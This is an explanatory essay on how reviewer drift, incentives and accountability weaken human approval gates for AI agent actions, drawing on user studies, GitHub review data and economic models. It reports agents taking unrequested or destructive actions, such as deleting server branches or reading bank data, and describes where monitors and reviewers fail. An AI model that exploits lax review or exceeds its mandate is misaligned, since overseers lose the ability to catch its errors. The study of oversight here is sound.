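# How accountability and incentives affect the care with which people review AI actions

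## What is reviewer drift, and how far does it go when people approve AI actions?

AI agents are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. They edit files, run commands, send messages and spend money. Some of these actions are irreversible, so many organisations use a human gate, where an action the agent proposes takes effect only if a person approves it. Reviewer drift happens when that person gradually starts to check less carefully, or to want stronger evidence of a fault before blocking an action, while the written rule stays the same.

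Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a typical case. A programmer told the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The programmer may only have meant the copies on their own machine. If the agent needs human approval, the programmer sees a permission request before the command runs. They can refuse with one click, but they first have to notice that the command would delete branches on the server.

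According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default at the time was to require approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of five commercial agents in May and June 2026, found that OpenAI's Codex also asked the user by default. It also recorded Claude approving the creation of an email draft by itself while the user's setting read "Needs approval", so the settings do not always show the user which actions will wait for their approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that even when a human does approve actions, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy says if those approvals are a formality.

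### Less checking, or a higher bar

Verification effort is the time and attention a reviewer spends checking an action against independent evidence. When it falls, a reviewer who used to open the changed files starts reading the summary instead, and later only the title. The blocking threshold is how strong the evidence of a fault must be before the reviewer blocks the action. When the threshold rises, the reviewer still notices an odd-looking deletion but lets it through because the last forty like it turned out fine.

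Both changes raise approvals, and they can look identical from the outside. Suppose a reviewer looks closely enough to find the evidence in 80% of faulty actions, and blocks 90% of the faults they find. They catch 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of faulty actions. Halving either rate lowers that to 36%. A clearer display of the evidence would help a reviewer who had stopped looking for it, but not one who still found faults and no longer cared enough to block them.

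Both changes may be reasonable. If the agent has improved, an ambiguous sign is weaker evidence of a fault than it was last year, and the likely benefit of checking may justify less effort from the reviewer.

Automation bias, a related idea with a longer history, is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. One result is the omission error, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. If the tests don't cover a fault, they don't flag it, and the developer misses it.

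A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. One command, "npm run analyze", looks routine, but the log just above the prompt shows that its script sends a report to an outside server. A player who approves the command makes a commission error.

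Drift is a change over time in how someone reviews. Growing automation bias could be one form of it, though a reviewer can also show automation bias on their first day.

### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, describes a coding study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own code or projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

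The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Both blocked 137 commands, and auto mode blocked another 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so 110 got past both.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it. Among those who met it after 50 or more prompts, about 5% did, while the automated check's block rate stayed flat. Reviewer drift within a single session probably explains part of this drop. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people tested at different points, and Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose those points at random. The testers who had already gone through 50 prompts may have been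 clicking quickly from the start.

The 17% is arguably more troubling than the 5%. Tiredness might explain the drop over the session, but it can't explain why roughly five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command near the beginning. Perhaps they brought the habit with them from earlier use of such tools. Or they may have had very little to lose, since the code was not theirs, no colleague would have to deal with the damage, and Anthropic mentions no reward for catching anything. No reanalysis of these 1,053 outcomes could separate the effects of fatigue and weak incentives. That would take a second group facing the same prompts with something at stake.

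There is also no figure for how often the testers refused safe commands, so it is hard to tell how much of the 13.6% came from recognizing danger and how much from occasional stray refusals. Anthropic reports that people refuse 3% of all permission prompts in ordinary use. A 5% block rate on clearly dangerous commands is not far above that, although it comes from hired testers rather than ordinary users.

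Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to justify making auto mode the default for most of its plans. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison still found the result about human reviewers easy to believe, and wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that "confirmation fatigue is real". He also pointed out that the automated check would still have let 11% of the commands through, and asked for independent confirmation of a separate claim about the product's resistance to hostile instructions hidden in files and web pages.

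### What ordinary users approve

Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though the earlier engineering post put the figure at 93%. An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, so users who approve 97% would be rejecting more than necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

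The 97% approval rate for commands looks suspicious because users of the same product, Claude Code, reject 39% of the plans it presents, which outline what the agent is about to do. These users evidently still read what the agent puts in front of them, but their scrutiny seems to depend on what they are being asked. The comparison isn't clean, because plans may simply be wrong more often than commands are. Still, users have more reason to reject a poor plan, which gets them a better result, than to reject a command, which mostly causes a delay and usually prevents no harm.

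*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 programmers and a later survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect this is an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges get a closer check from 76.6%, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. One interviewee said blanket approval was attractive because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

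Many users go further and turn off permission prompts for some or all actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules to allow shell commands. Most of those rules were so broad that they effectively allowed anything, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

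*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. This is not strictly reviewer drift, since the user has changed the rule, but the difference has no practical importance for an employer whose policy still says that a person approves each action. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user had little information to judge it by.

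These users had their own files at risk, which suggests that having something to lose does not solve the problem by itself. Another Anthropic analysis is consistent with this. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and the figures count only actions that went through. It is unknown how many such actions the manual reviewers blocked.

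### Gates where people do better

Human reviewers' catch rates vary, and can be well above 13.6%. Across more than 40,000 plays of Wauters's game, the average player caught about two in three threats. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of those 7.

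| Set-up | How common were bad actions? | What did reviewers know? | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: coding sessions | One per session | That they were under evaluation, but not for what | 13.6% |
| Wauters: timed game | About 34% of commands | That threats were coming | About two thirds |
| Yan: simulated day | 7 of 18 actions | The tasks the user had set the agent | 59.6% |

People probably find more faults when faults are common and they expect them, but the three set-ups also differ in the people, the kind of fault and the consequences of refusing. The game deducted points both for approving threats and for blocking safe commands. Even so, some players caught the threats by refusing nearly everything. Although 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five of the safe commands. Yan's participants did not refuse indiscriminately, since 94.1%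 of the actions that the task required still went ahead. Their judgement varied widely between actions. Only 7 of the 34 let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, while 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which sounds helpful but which nobody had asked for either.

Bad actions are rare in most real work. The first row of the table is the closest to real work in that respect, and it has the worst result.

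### Drift over months

None of these studies follows the same reviewer for long. The closest thing to a field measurement of drift comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A proposed change there, called a pull request, waits until somebody reviews it. This review is also a human gate, though a slower and more public one. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests over about seven months, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. When each person's record was split at its midpoint, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

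In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by humans fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' changes had not got shorter either. Yu and colleagues offer three possible explanations: reviewers had correctly learned to trust the agents; a growing backlog led them to approve more (the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5); or they had got used to approving and stopped checking carefully. Yu and colleagues favour the last, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.556).

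That argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment largely to explain what is wrong. Someone who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less, whether they have stopped paying attention or the code has improved. All four agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of code quality. The same people's approval rate for AI work rose by six or seven percentage points over some months as they gained experience, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from checking less carefully, how much from a higher threshold for blocking code, and how much was justified. The rise was also much more gradual than in Anthropic's test sessions, and these reviewers started out approving less than a third of the time. This may be partly because GitHub reviews carry the reviewer's name and remain visible.

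People who approve more AI actions automatically may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses the company's own records from late 2025 and early 2026, reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with newcomers approving each step beforehand and experienced users watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, also shows active oversight, with users interrupting or pushing back on 50.2% of prompts.

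Interruptions can replace an approval gate for some actions but not others. When Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People were mostly steering the work. This oversight is useful and would catch an agent rewriting the wrong module over ten minutes, but it would not catch a one-line command that deletes the branches on a server, because the branches would be gone before the user could react.

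### Is the design at fault?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put much of the blame on how companies build and deploy agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, in a form that suits software better than readers. Prompts arrive one after another, and users learn to click through them. With long use, reviewers then lose the skills and the understanding of the situation that they need to notice problems, an effect the paper describes as "Oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

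They also raise a more speculative worry, that AI systems could drift along with their reviewers. Developers often train and evaluate these systems on signals of user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever comes with a fluent explanation, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make later reviewers even less careful.

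This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence comes from other automated systems, from chatbots and from developers' accounts of their own boredom, and the training loop remains an unmeasured possibility. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. That seems fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

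Mitchell and colleagues observe that with most current agents, the user is also the overseer. The programmer who has to stop the branches from being deleted is the same person who asked for the clean-up and wants it finished. They recommend separating the two roles because anyone who benefits from an approval has a reason to give it.

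## Why might a well-informed reviewer stop checking?

Reviewers who gain nothing from approving an action can still have a reason to approve it without looking, because checking takes effort and most checks find nothing wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a code change as a decision that weighs the effort of reviewing it against the benefit. Working out what the change should do, reading all of it and running the tests take far more effort than clicking approve. If the harm from a missed defect seems distant, even people who mean to be careful can rationally decide to skim.

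Economists would write the decision as an inequality. Checking an action pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the fault rate (the share of proposed actions that are faulty), d is the chance that a check finds the fault if there is one, L is the loss from a missed fault, and c is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the loss that an average check prevents. A reviewer deciding whether to check will use their own L, which may be much smaller than the organisation's.

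### A $20 check that is worth 40 cents

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's actions are faulty, a check finds 80% of the faults, and each missed fault costs the organisation $5,000. An average check then saves 0.005 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $20. If a check takes $3 worth of effort, the organisation benefits from having every action checked.

Now suppose the organisation traces one missed fault in ten to the reviewer who approved it, who then loses $1,000 in pay or prospects. A missed fault therefore costs the reviewer $100 on average, so the same check is worth 0.005 × 0.8 × $100, or $0.40, to the reviewer, which is less than the $3 of effort it takes.

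A reviewer who knows all of these numbers may still not check, so training reviewers about the risks wouldn't help. The organisation could get the reviewer to check by tracing 75% of missed faults, raising the penalty to $7,500, or making a check easy enough to cost less than 40 cents. Otherwise the reviewer will check only when the fault rate exceeds 3.75%, while the organisation would want checks at any rate above 0.075%.

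If the reviewer is salaried, the employer bears the $3 because it pays for their time. The reviewer bears only the tedium and the delay to their other work, and if that burden is equivalent to 30 cents, they will check after all. A programmer who approves actions on their own files bears most of the damage as well as the effort, so there is little gap between private and organisational losses. Many such users still approve by default, so a small L can't be the whole explanation.

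Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, work out a fuller version of the inequality. A worker hands a task to an AI system and chooses how much effort, s, to put into verifying the output. Verification gains the worker

(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

The AI succeeds with probability p_a, so 1 − p_a is the fault rate. φ(s) is the chance of finding a fault, which rises with effort but by less and less, and C_v(s) is the cost of that effort. The expression in square brackets replaces L. A worker who finds a fault must redo the task at a cost of C_w, and succeeds with probability p_w. Succeeding rather than failing is worth b + ℓ to the worker, the benefit of success plus the loss avoided. So a reviewer who must fix whatever they block has an extra reason to check less carefully.

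As the AI improves, the amount of checking that is best for the worker falls, and it can reach zero while faults still occur. One example uses Huang and colleagues' illustrative payoffs, with a redo cost of 2.5 and a worker who is fairly good at spotting errors (a verification reliability of 1). If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker's best effort is 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 90% it is 0.13, and at about 94% the worker stops checking, although one task in 16 still goes wrong. Uncaught faults fall over this range, from about 15% of tasks to 6%, because the AI's improvement outweighs the loss of checking.

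Huang and colleagues show that access to AI can leave an institution worse off even when the worker has no bias or mistaken belief. They assume, plausibly, that the institution has more at stake in the work's success than the worker does. A worker who is bad at spotting errors may delegate work that they would have done better themselves, and a more capable AI can lead more such workers to do so. A small change in ability can be enough to move a worker from doing the work to delegating it unchecked.

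To show how their model could use real data, Huang and colleagues took records of one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician alone matched the experts on 17 of 38 cases, and the AI alone on 14. With the AI, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time. This is what we would expect from someone giving up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases is far too small to support that conclusion, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test.

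### Accepting advice worse than one's own judgement

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right and P_H the probability that the person would be right without it. A correct final answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one incurs a penalty β, and working out an answer takes effort λ.

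Accepting has an expected payoff of P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, which simplifies to P_AI × (γ + β) − β. Working alone has an expected payoff of P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ. The person accepts if accepting pays at least as well. Cancelling the β on each side and dividing by γ + β leaves

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose P_H is 0.85, λ is 0.01, and γ and β are both 0.05. Then λ/(γ + β) is 0.10, so a person who would be right 85% of the time does better on average by accepting advice that is right more than 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, both choices have an expected payoff of 0.025.

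This is overreliance, which means accepting AI output when one's own judgement would have done better. Holstein and colleagues stress that it can arise "even under perfect information", since the person in the model knows both probabilities. Making the reward and the penalty ten times larger would shrink the gap from ten percentage points to one, but the gap would disappear only if the work took no effort. They propose a bonus for solving tasks independently and tested it in an experiment with 180 people.

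Whether this is a misalignment of incentives, as Holstein and colleagues call it, depends on what the organisation has at stake. In the example, ten percentage points of accuracy are worth 0.01 to the person, which exactly offsets the effort of checking. An organisation with the same stakes that also took its employee's effort into account should be as willing for them to accept the AI's answer as to check it. The incentives diverge when a mistake costs the organisation far more than it costs the person, as in the $5,000 example.

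### How much evidence before blocking

A reviewer who does look still has to decide how suspicious an action must be before they block it. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard way to analyse such choices, signal detection theory. The reviewer can block a faulty action, approve a faulty action, block a safe one or approve a safe one. The expected value of any threshold for blocking is the sum of these four outcomes' payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

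Raising the threshold slightly lets through a few more faulty actions and spares a few more safe ones. At the best threshold these two effects balance, which happens when

likelihood ratio = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong block)/(cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the action were faulty than if it were safe. Each loss is how much worse the wrong decision about an action is than the right one.

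At a fault rate of 0.5%, (1 − p)/p is 199. If a wrong block costs the organisation $50 and a miss costs it $5,000, its best threshold is 199 × 50/5,000, or about 2. A wrong block might cost the reviewer $20, because it annoys colleagues and causes a delay that everyone notices, while a miss might cost them $100 on average. The reviewer's best threshold would then be 199 × 20/100, or about 40.

| | Using the organisation's costs | Using the reviewer's own costs |
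|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed to block | About 2 | About 40 |
| Probability of a fault at that point | 1% | 17% |
| Faulty actions blocked | 74% | 20% |
| Safe actions blocked | 9% | 0.2% |

The last two rows also assume that the evidence for good actions and the evidence for bad actions each follow a bell curve, with the centres two standard deviations apart. The reviewer looks equally hard and sees the same evidence in both columns, so the change in private payoffs alone cuts the catch rate from about three in four to one in five.

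At these prices, a reviewer who blocked 9% of safe actions would still be serving the organisation well. Per thousand actions, the reviewer would wrongly block about 89 and catch between three and four faults. The wrong blocks would cost about $4,500, while the catches would save about $18,600. But the reviewer would probably get complaints every day.

Real reviewers are unlikely to follow the formula closely. Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments don't easily adapt their thresholds to the payoffs. The calculation shows which way private costs push a reviewer's threshold, but the threshold may move less than calculated.

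### How uneventful approvals lead to drift

Reviewers can gradually check less even if their incentives stay the same. They rarely know the fault rate, so they have to estimate it, and they have a reason to lower their estimate each time they approve an action and nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a new reviewer starts out as if they had already seen one fault in 20 actions, an estimate of 5%. With $100 at stake, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $100, or $4, which is more than the $3 it costs. After seven more actions without a fault, the estimate falls to one in 27 and the check is worth only $2.96, so they stop checking. They also need stronger evidence to block an action. With the reviewer's private costs, the likelihood ratio they require rises from about 4 when they believe the fault rate is 5% to about 40 when they believe it is 0.5%. As a result, they now allow a slightly odd command that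 they would have blocked in their first week.

Up to this point the reviewer is learning correctly from experience. But once they stop checking, they hear only about the faults that come back to them. If the true fault rate is 0.5% and one missed fault in ten comes back, the rate will look like 0.05%. At that rate a check would be worth only $2, even to the organisation. So a conscientious reviewer who cared about the $5,000 as much as their employer does could still wrongly conclude, because they had stopped checking, that a check wasn't worth $3. In Huang and colleagues' model, too, workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much, and the institution loses out more often.

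The best evidence that people respond to rarity in this way comes from visual search, where participants look for targets such as weapons in images of luggage. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change.

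The true shift may be smaller, because fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with usable data, and smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which can be a sign that unimpressive results went unpublished. The direction of the shift still seems secure. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

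It is less clear how far this applies to people approving AI actions. The shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and few reviewers get that feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people have shifted the other way, counting milder cases as targets when clear ones became scarce. An approval that causes no visible trouble may feel like confirmation and have the same effect as feedback, but the visual search experiments didn't test that.

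Raising the stakes may only partly make up for the rarity of faults. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. Telling reviewers the true fault rate may not be enough either. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that expectations from experience affect people's searches differently than expectations from instructions. This is one argument for planted faults, which change what reviewers experience.

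### When is rare checking a mistake?

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have often described infrequent monitoring of automation as complacency. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to this in the early 2000s. An operator with many instruments can't watch them all at once, and an instrument that hardly ever fails deserves only an occasional glance. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency, because even an ideal operator, dividing their attention as well as anyone could, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the failure happens.

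Reliable automation doesn't by itself make rare checking sensible, though. To tell whether it is sensible, someone has to work out how often an ideal operator would check and compare that with how often the real operator did. In the dollar example, an organisation with a 0.5% fault rate should want every action checked, so a reviewer who approves everything unread would be failing at their job. If the rate fell to 0.05%, a check would be worth $2 and cost $3, so the organisation should want no checks and the same reviewer would be doing the right thing.

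*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this comparison for a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. The model scores how well participants divided their attention. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation scored worse, which supports the charge of complacency. But the model's best strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. This is hard to reconcile with the checking inequality, where a lower fault rate makes every check less valuable. Under that inequality, good operators would check more reliable automation less often, so part of the difference in scores may not be complacency.

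The comparison is harder still for an organisation that relies on human reviewers, because it needs to know the fault rate and mostly learns about faults from the same reviewers whose care is in doubt. For Anthropic's 1,053 testers, by contrast, reading one clearly dangerous command took only a few seconds, so the effort of checking (c) was tiny. But their own loss from missing it (L) may have been close to zero, so checking might not have been worth even a few seconds to them.

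### Paying for the part of the job that shows

Many reviewers also have a queue to clear, and counting approvals is much easier than measuring how carefully someone read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats a press report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week, which people still review. It adds that we can't tell from this number how closely anyone looked or whether the review changed any decision.

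Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer wants two things and can measure only one. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect curiosity and writing in favour of whatever is on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that pay affects how people divide their attention among their duties as well as making them work harder.

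In the model, a worker splits their attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and how tired they get depends only on the total. On a fixed wage, they willingly do a certain amount of work and split it as the employer asks, since they don't care how it is split. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, any attention the worker gives to the unmeasured task costs them some of the bonus, so they give it none. If the job has no value without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind taking financial risks.

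At a human gate, the measured task would be clearing the queue and the unmeasured one examining the evidence. The fit is imperfect, because most actions are safe, and a reviewer who approves everything unread still lets a lot of useful work through. But Holmstrom and Milgrom have a more general result that doesn't need the unmeasured task to be essential. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus for the measured one has the same sign as

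B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is how much unmeasured effort each unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose a unit of effort on speed is worth $10 and displaces half a unit of checking, and a full unit of checking is worth $30. Then B₁ − kB₂ is 10 − 15, or −5, so the organisation would do better to pay nothing for speed, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure. If working faster made people check more, k would be negative and the case for a speed bonus would be stronger.

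Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise employers to give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. For AI agents, that would mean not giving delivery targets to whoever approves the actions. This is another reason to separate the user from the overseer, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

### Habit, fatigue and pride

The bonus in the multitask model has such a drastic effect because the worker doesn't care which task they do, but many reviewers do care. Someone who would be ashamed to approve a deletion they hadn't read gets a benefit from checking that the $0.40 doesn't include. If they value that benefit at $2.60 or more per check, checking is worth the $3 of effort. The experiments in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* support the idea that such motives matter. Intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task well for its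 own sake, made people less prone to miss rare targets.

Fatigue fits into the inequality more easily, because checking takes a tired reviewer more effort and is less likely to reveal the fault. *Beyond detection rate* applies signal detection theory to the way sustained attention declines over time. Tired people may become unable to tell a fault from a safe action, or they may need more evidence before they respond, and the theory helps to separate the two. But choice doesn't fully explain fatigue, because attention lapses even when people have every reason to stay alert, and a bigger penalty for missing a fault doesn't extend the time a reviewer can concentrate.

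The inequality fits habit less well, because it describes a decision and a habitual click hardly involves one. A programmer who approves a prompt every ten seconds probably isn't estimating the fault rate each time. They may have had good reasons to approve quickly when the habit formed, and then kept doing it on a project where the agent can do far more damage.

The economic account is more useful without extra terms for factors such as pride or the difficulty of breaking a habit. With a term for each, it would fit any behaviour and explain very little. In its plain form, it makes a testable prediction. If reviewers stop checking mainly because they have little to lose, they should start again as soon as they learn that they will have to answer for a missed fault. That news should make much less difference if they stop mainly out of habit or exhaustion.

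## Does having to answer for one's decision process reduce automation bias?

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois and Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center tested this prediction by having people fly simulated aircraft with an automated aid that was usually right. Some participants expected to have to justify how they had reached their decisions. Psychologists call this process accountability, as distinct from outcome accountability, which is expecting to answer for how a decision turned out.

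### Telling pilots that they are accountable

In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

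The second result is much weaker evidence than the first, because the researchers found it by grouping the pilots afterwards by what they said about themselves. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more, whatever the experimenters do, so the result doesn't show how to make a careless pilot careful. The lack of an effect from imposed accountability is also hard to interpret, because professional pilots answer for their flying throughout their careers, and an experimenter's announcement may have added little to the accountability they already felt.

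Two summaries from 1996 seem more encouraging. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, report that people who "perceived themselves as accountable" were less prone to automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report the same for both students and commercial pilots. Both summaries leave out whether telling the pilots they were accountable helped. They are probably early reports of the same experiments that appeared in 1998 and 2000, so they shouldn't count as extra evidence.

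The 1998 study also found that pilots describing their decisions often "remembered" cues that they had expected but that were not there. This is a problem for process accountability, which depends on people explaining how they decided, because a reviewer could honestly describe evidence that they never looked at.

### Answerable for what?

For experiments with students, the researchers used a simpler flight task, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or they passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and told them which button to press. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could catch every error by checking the map and gauges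 on the same screen.

Skitka had 80 students do the task, half of them with the aid. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid.

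Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). If people stop looking because they feel the machine is responsible, holding them responsible should help. But a correlation among 39 students can't show that this is the cause. Some may have relied on the aid out of boredom and called this off-loading responsibility because the questionnaire used the phrase.

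Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the idea directly in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, an experiment with 181 people who were not pilots. One group was not accountable. The other four were accountable for their overall performance, accuracy, response speed or tracking (keeping the symbol on its target).

The groups accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than the unaccountable group, and verified the aid's directions more. The groups accountable for speed or tracking verified them less than the unaccountable group did.

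All four of these groups were accountable, but two checked more because of what they expected to answer for. People who will have to explain their accuracy have a reason to look at the gauge before pressing a button. Those who must explain their tracking have a reason to watch the moving target and leave the gauges to the aid, and those who must explain their speed can respond fastest by doing whatever the aid says. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts the same shift of attention when an employer pays for one of two duties, and in this experiment having to answer for speed seems to have had the same effect as a speed bonus.

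The two results are easier to compare because they come from a single experiment, in which the groups differed in what they had to answer for. If one laboratory had found that accountability increased checking and another that it reduced checking, the difference might have come from the participants or the reliability of the aid.

An employer who tells reviewers that they are "accountable for the approval queue" has therefore left out the important part, which is what they will be questioned about. The reviewers might expect questions about the deletion they approved this morning, or about the forty requests still waiting.

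### Could the goals have done it without the accountability?

Each accountable group also learned what the researchers wanted from it. People who have a specific goal tend to pursue it, so telling participants to be accurate might have worked just as well as making them answer for their accuracy. This matters in practice because setting a goal takes much less effort than having reviewers explain their decisions.

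The result for the group accountable for overall performance counts somewhat against this objection. That group had no narrow goal and had as much reason to attend to the joystick as to the gauges, but it still made fewer errors than the unaccountable group. However, "do well at everything" is also a goal, though a vague one. The objection also explains the results for the speed and tracking groups well, since people trying to be fast will check less whether or not anyone asks about it later.

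The experiment can't separate the two explanations because its only unaccountable group had none of these specific goals. Doing so would have required groups with the same goals but nobody to answer to. If people with an accuracy goal and no accountability had verified as much as the accountable ones, the goal alone would have been enough.

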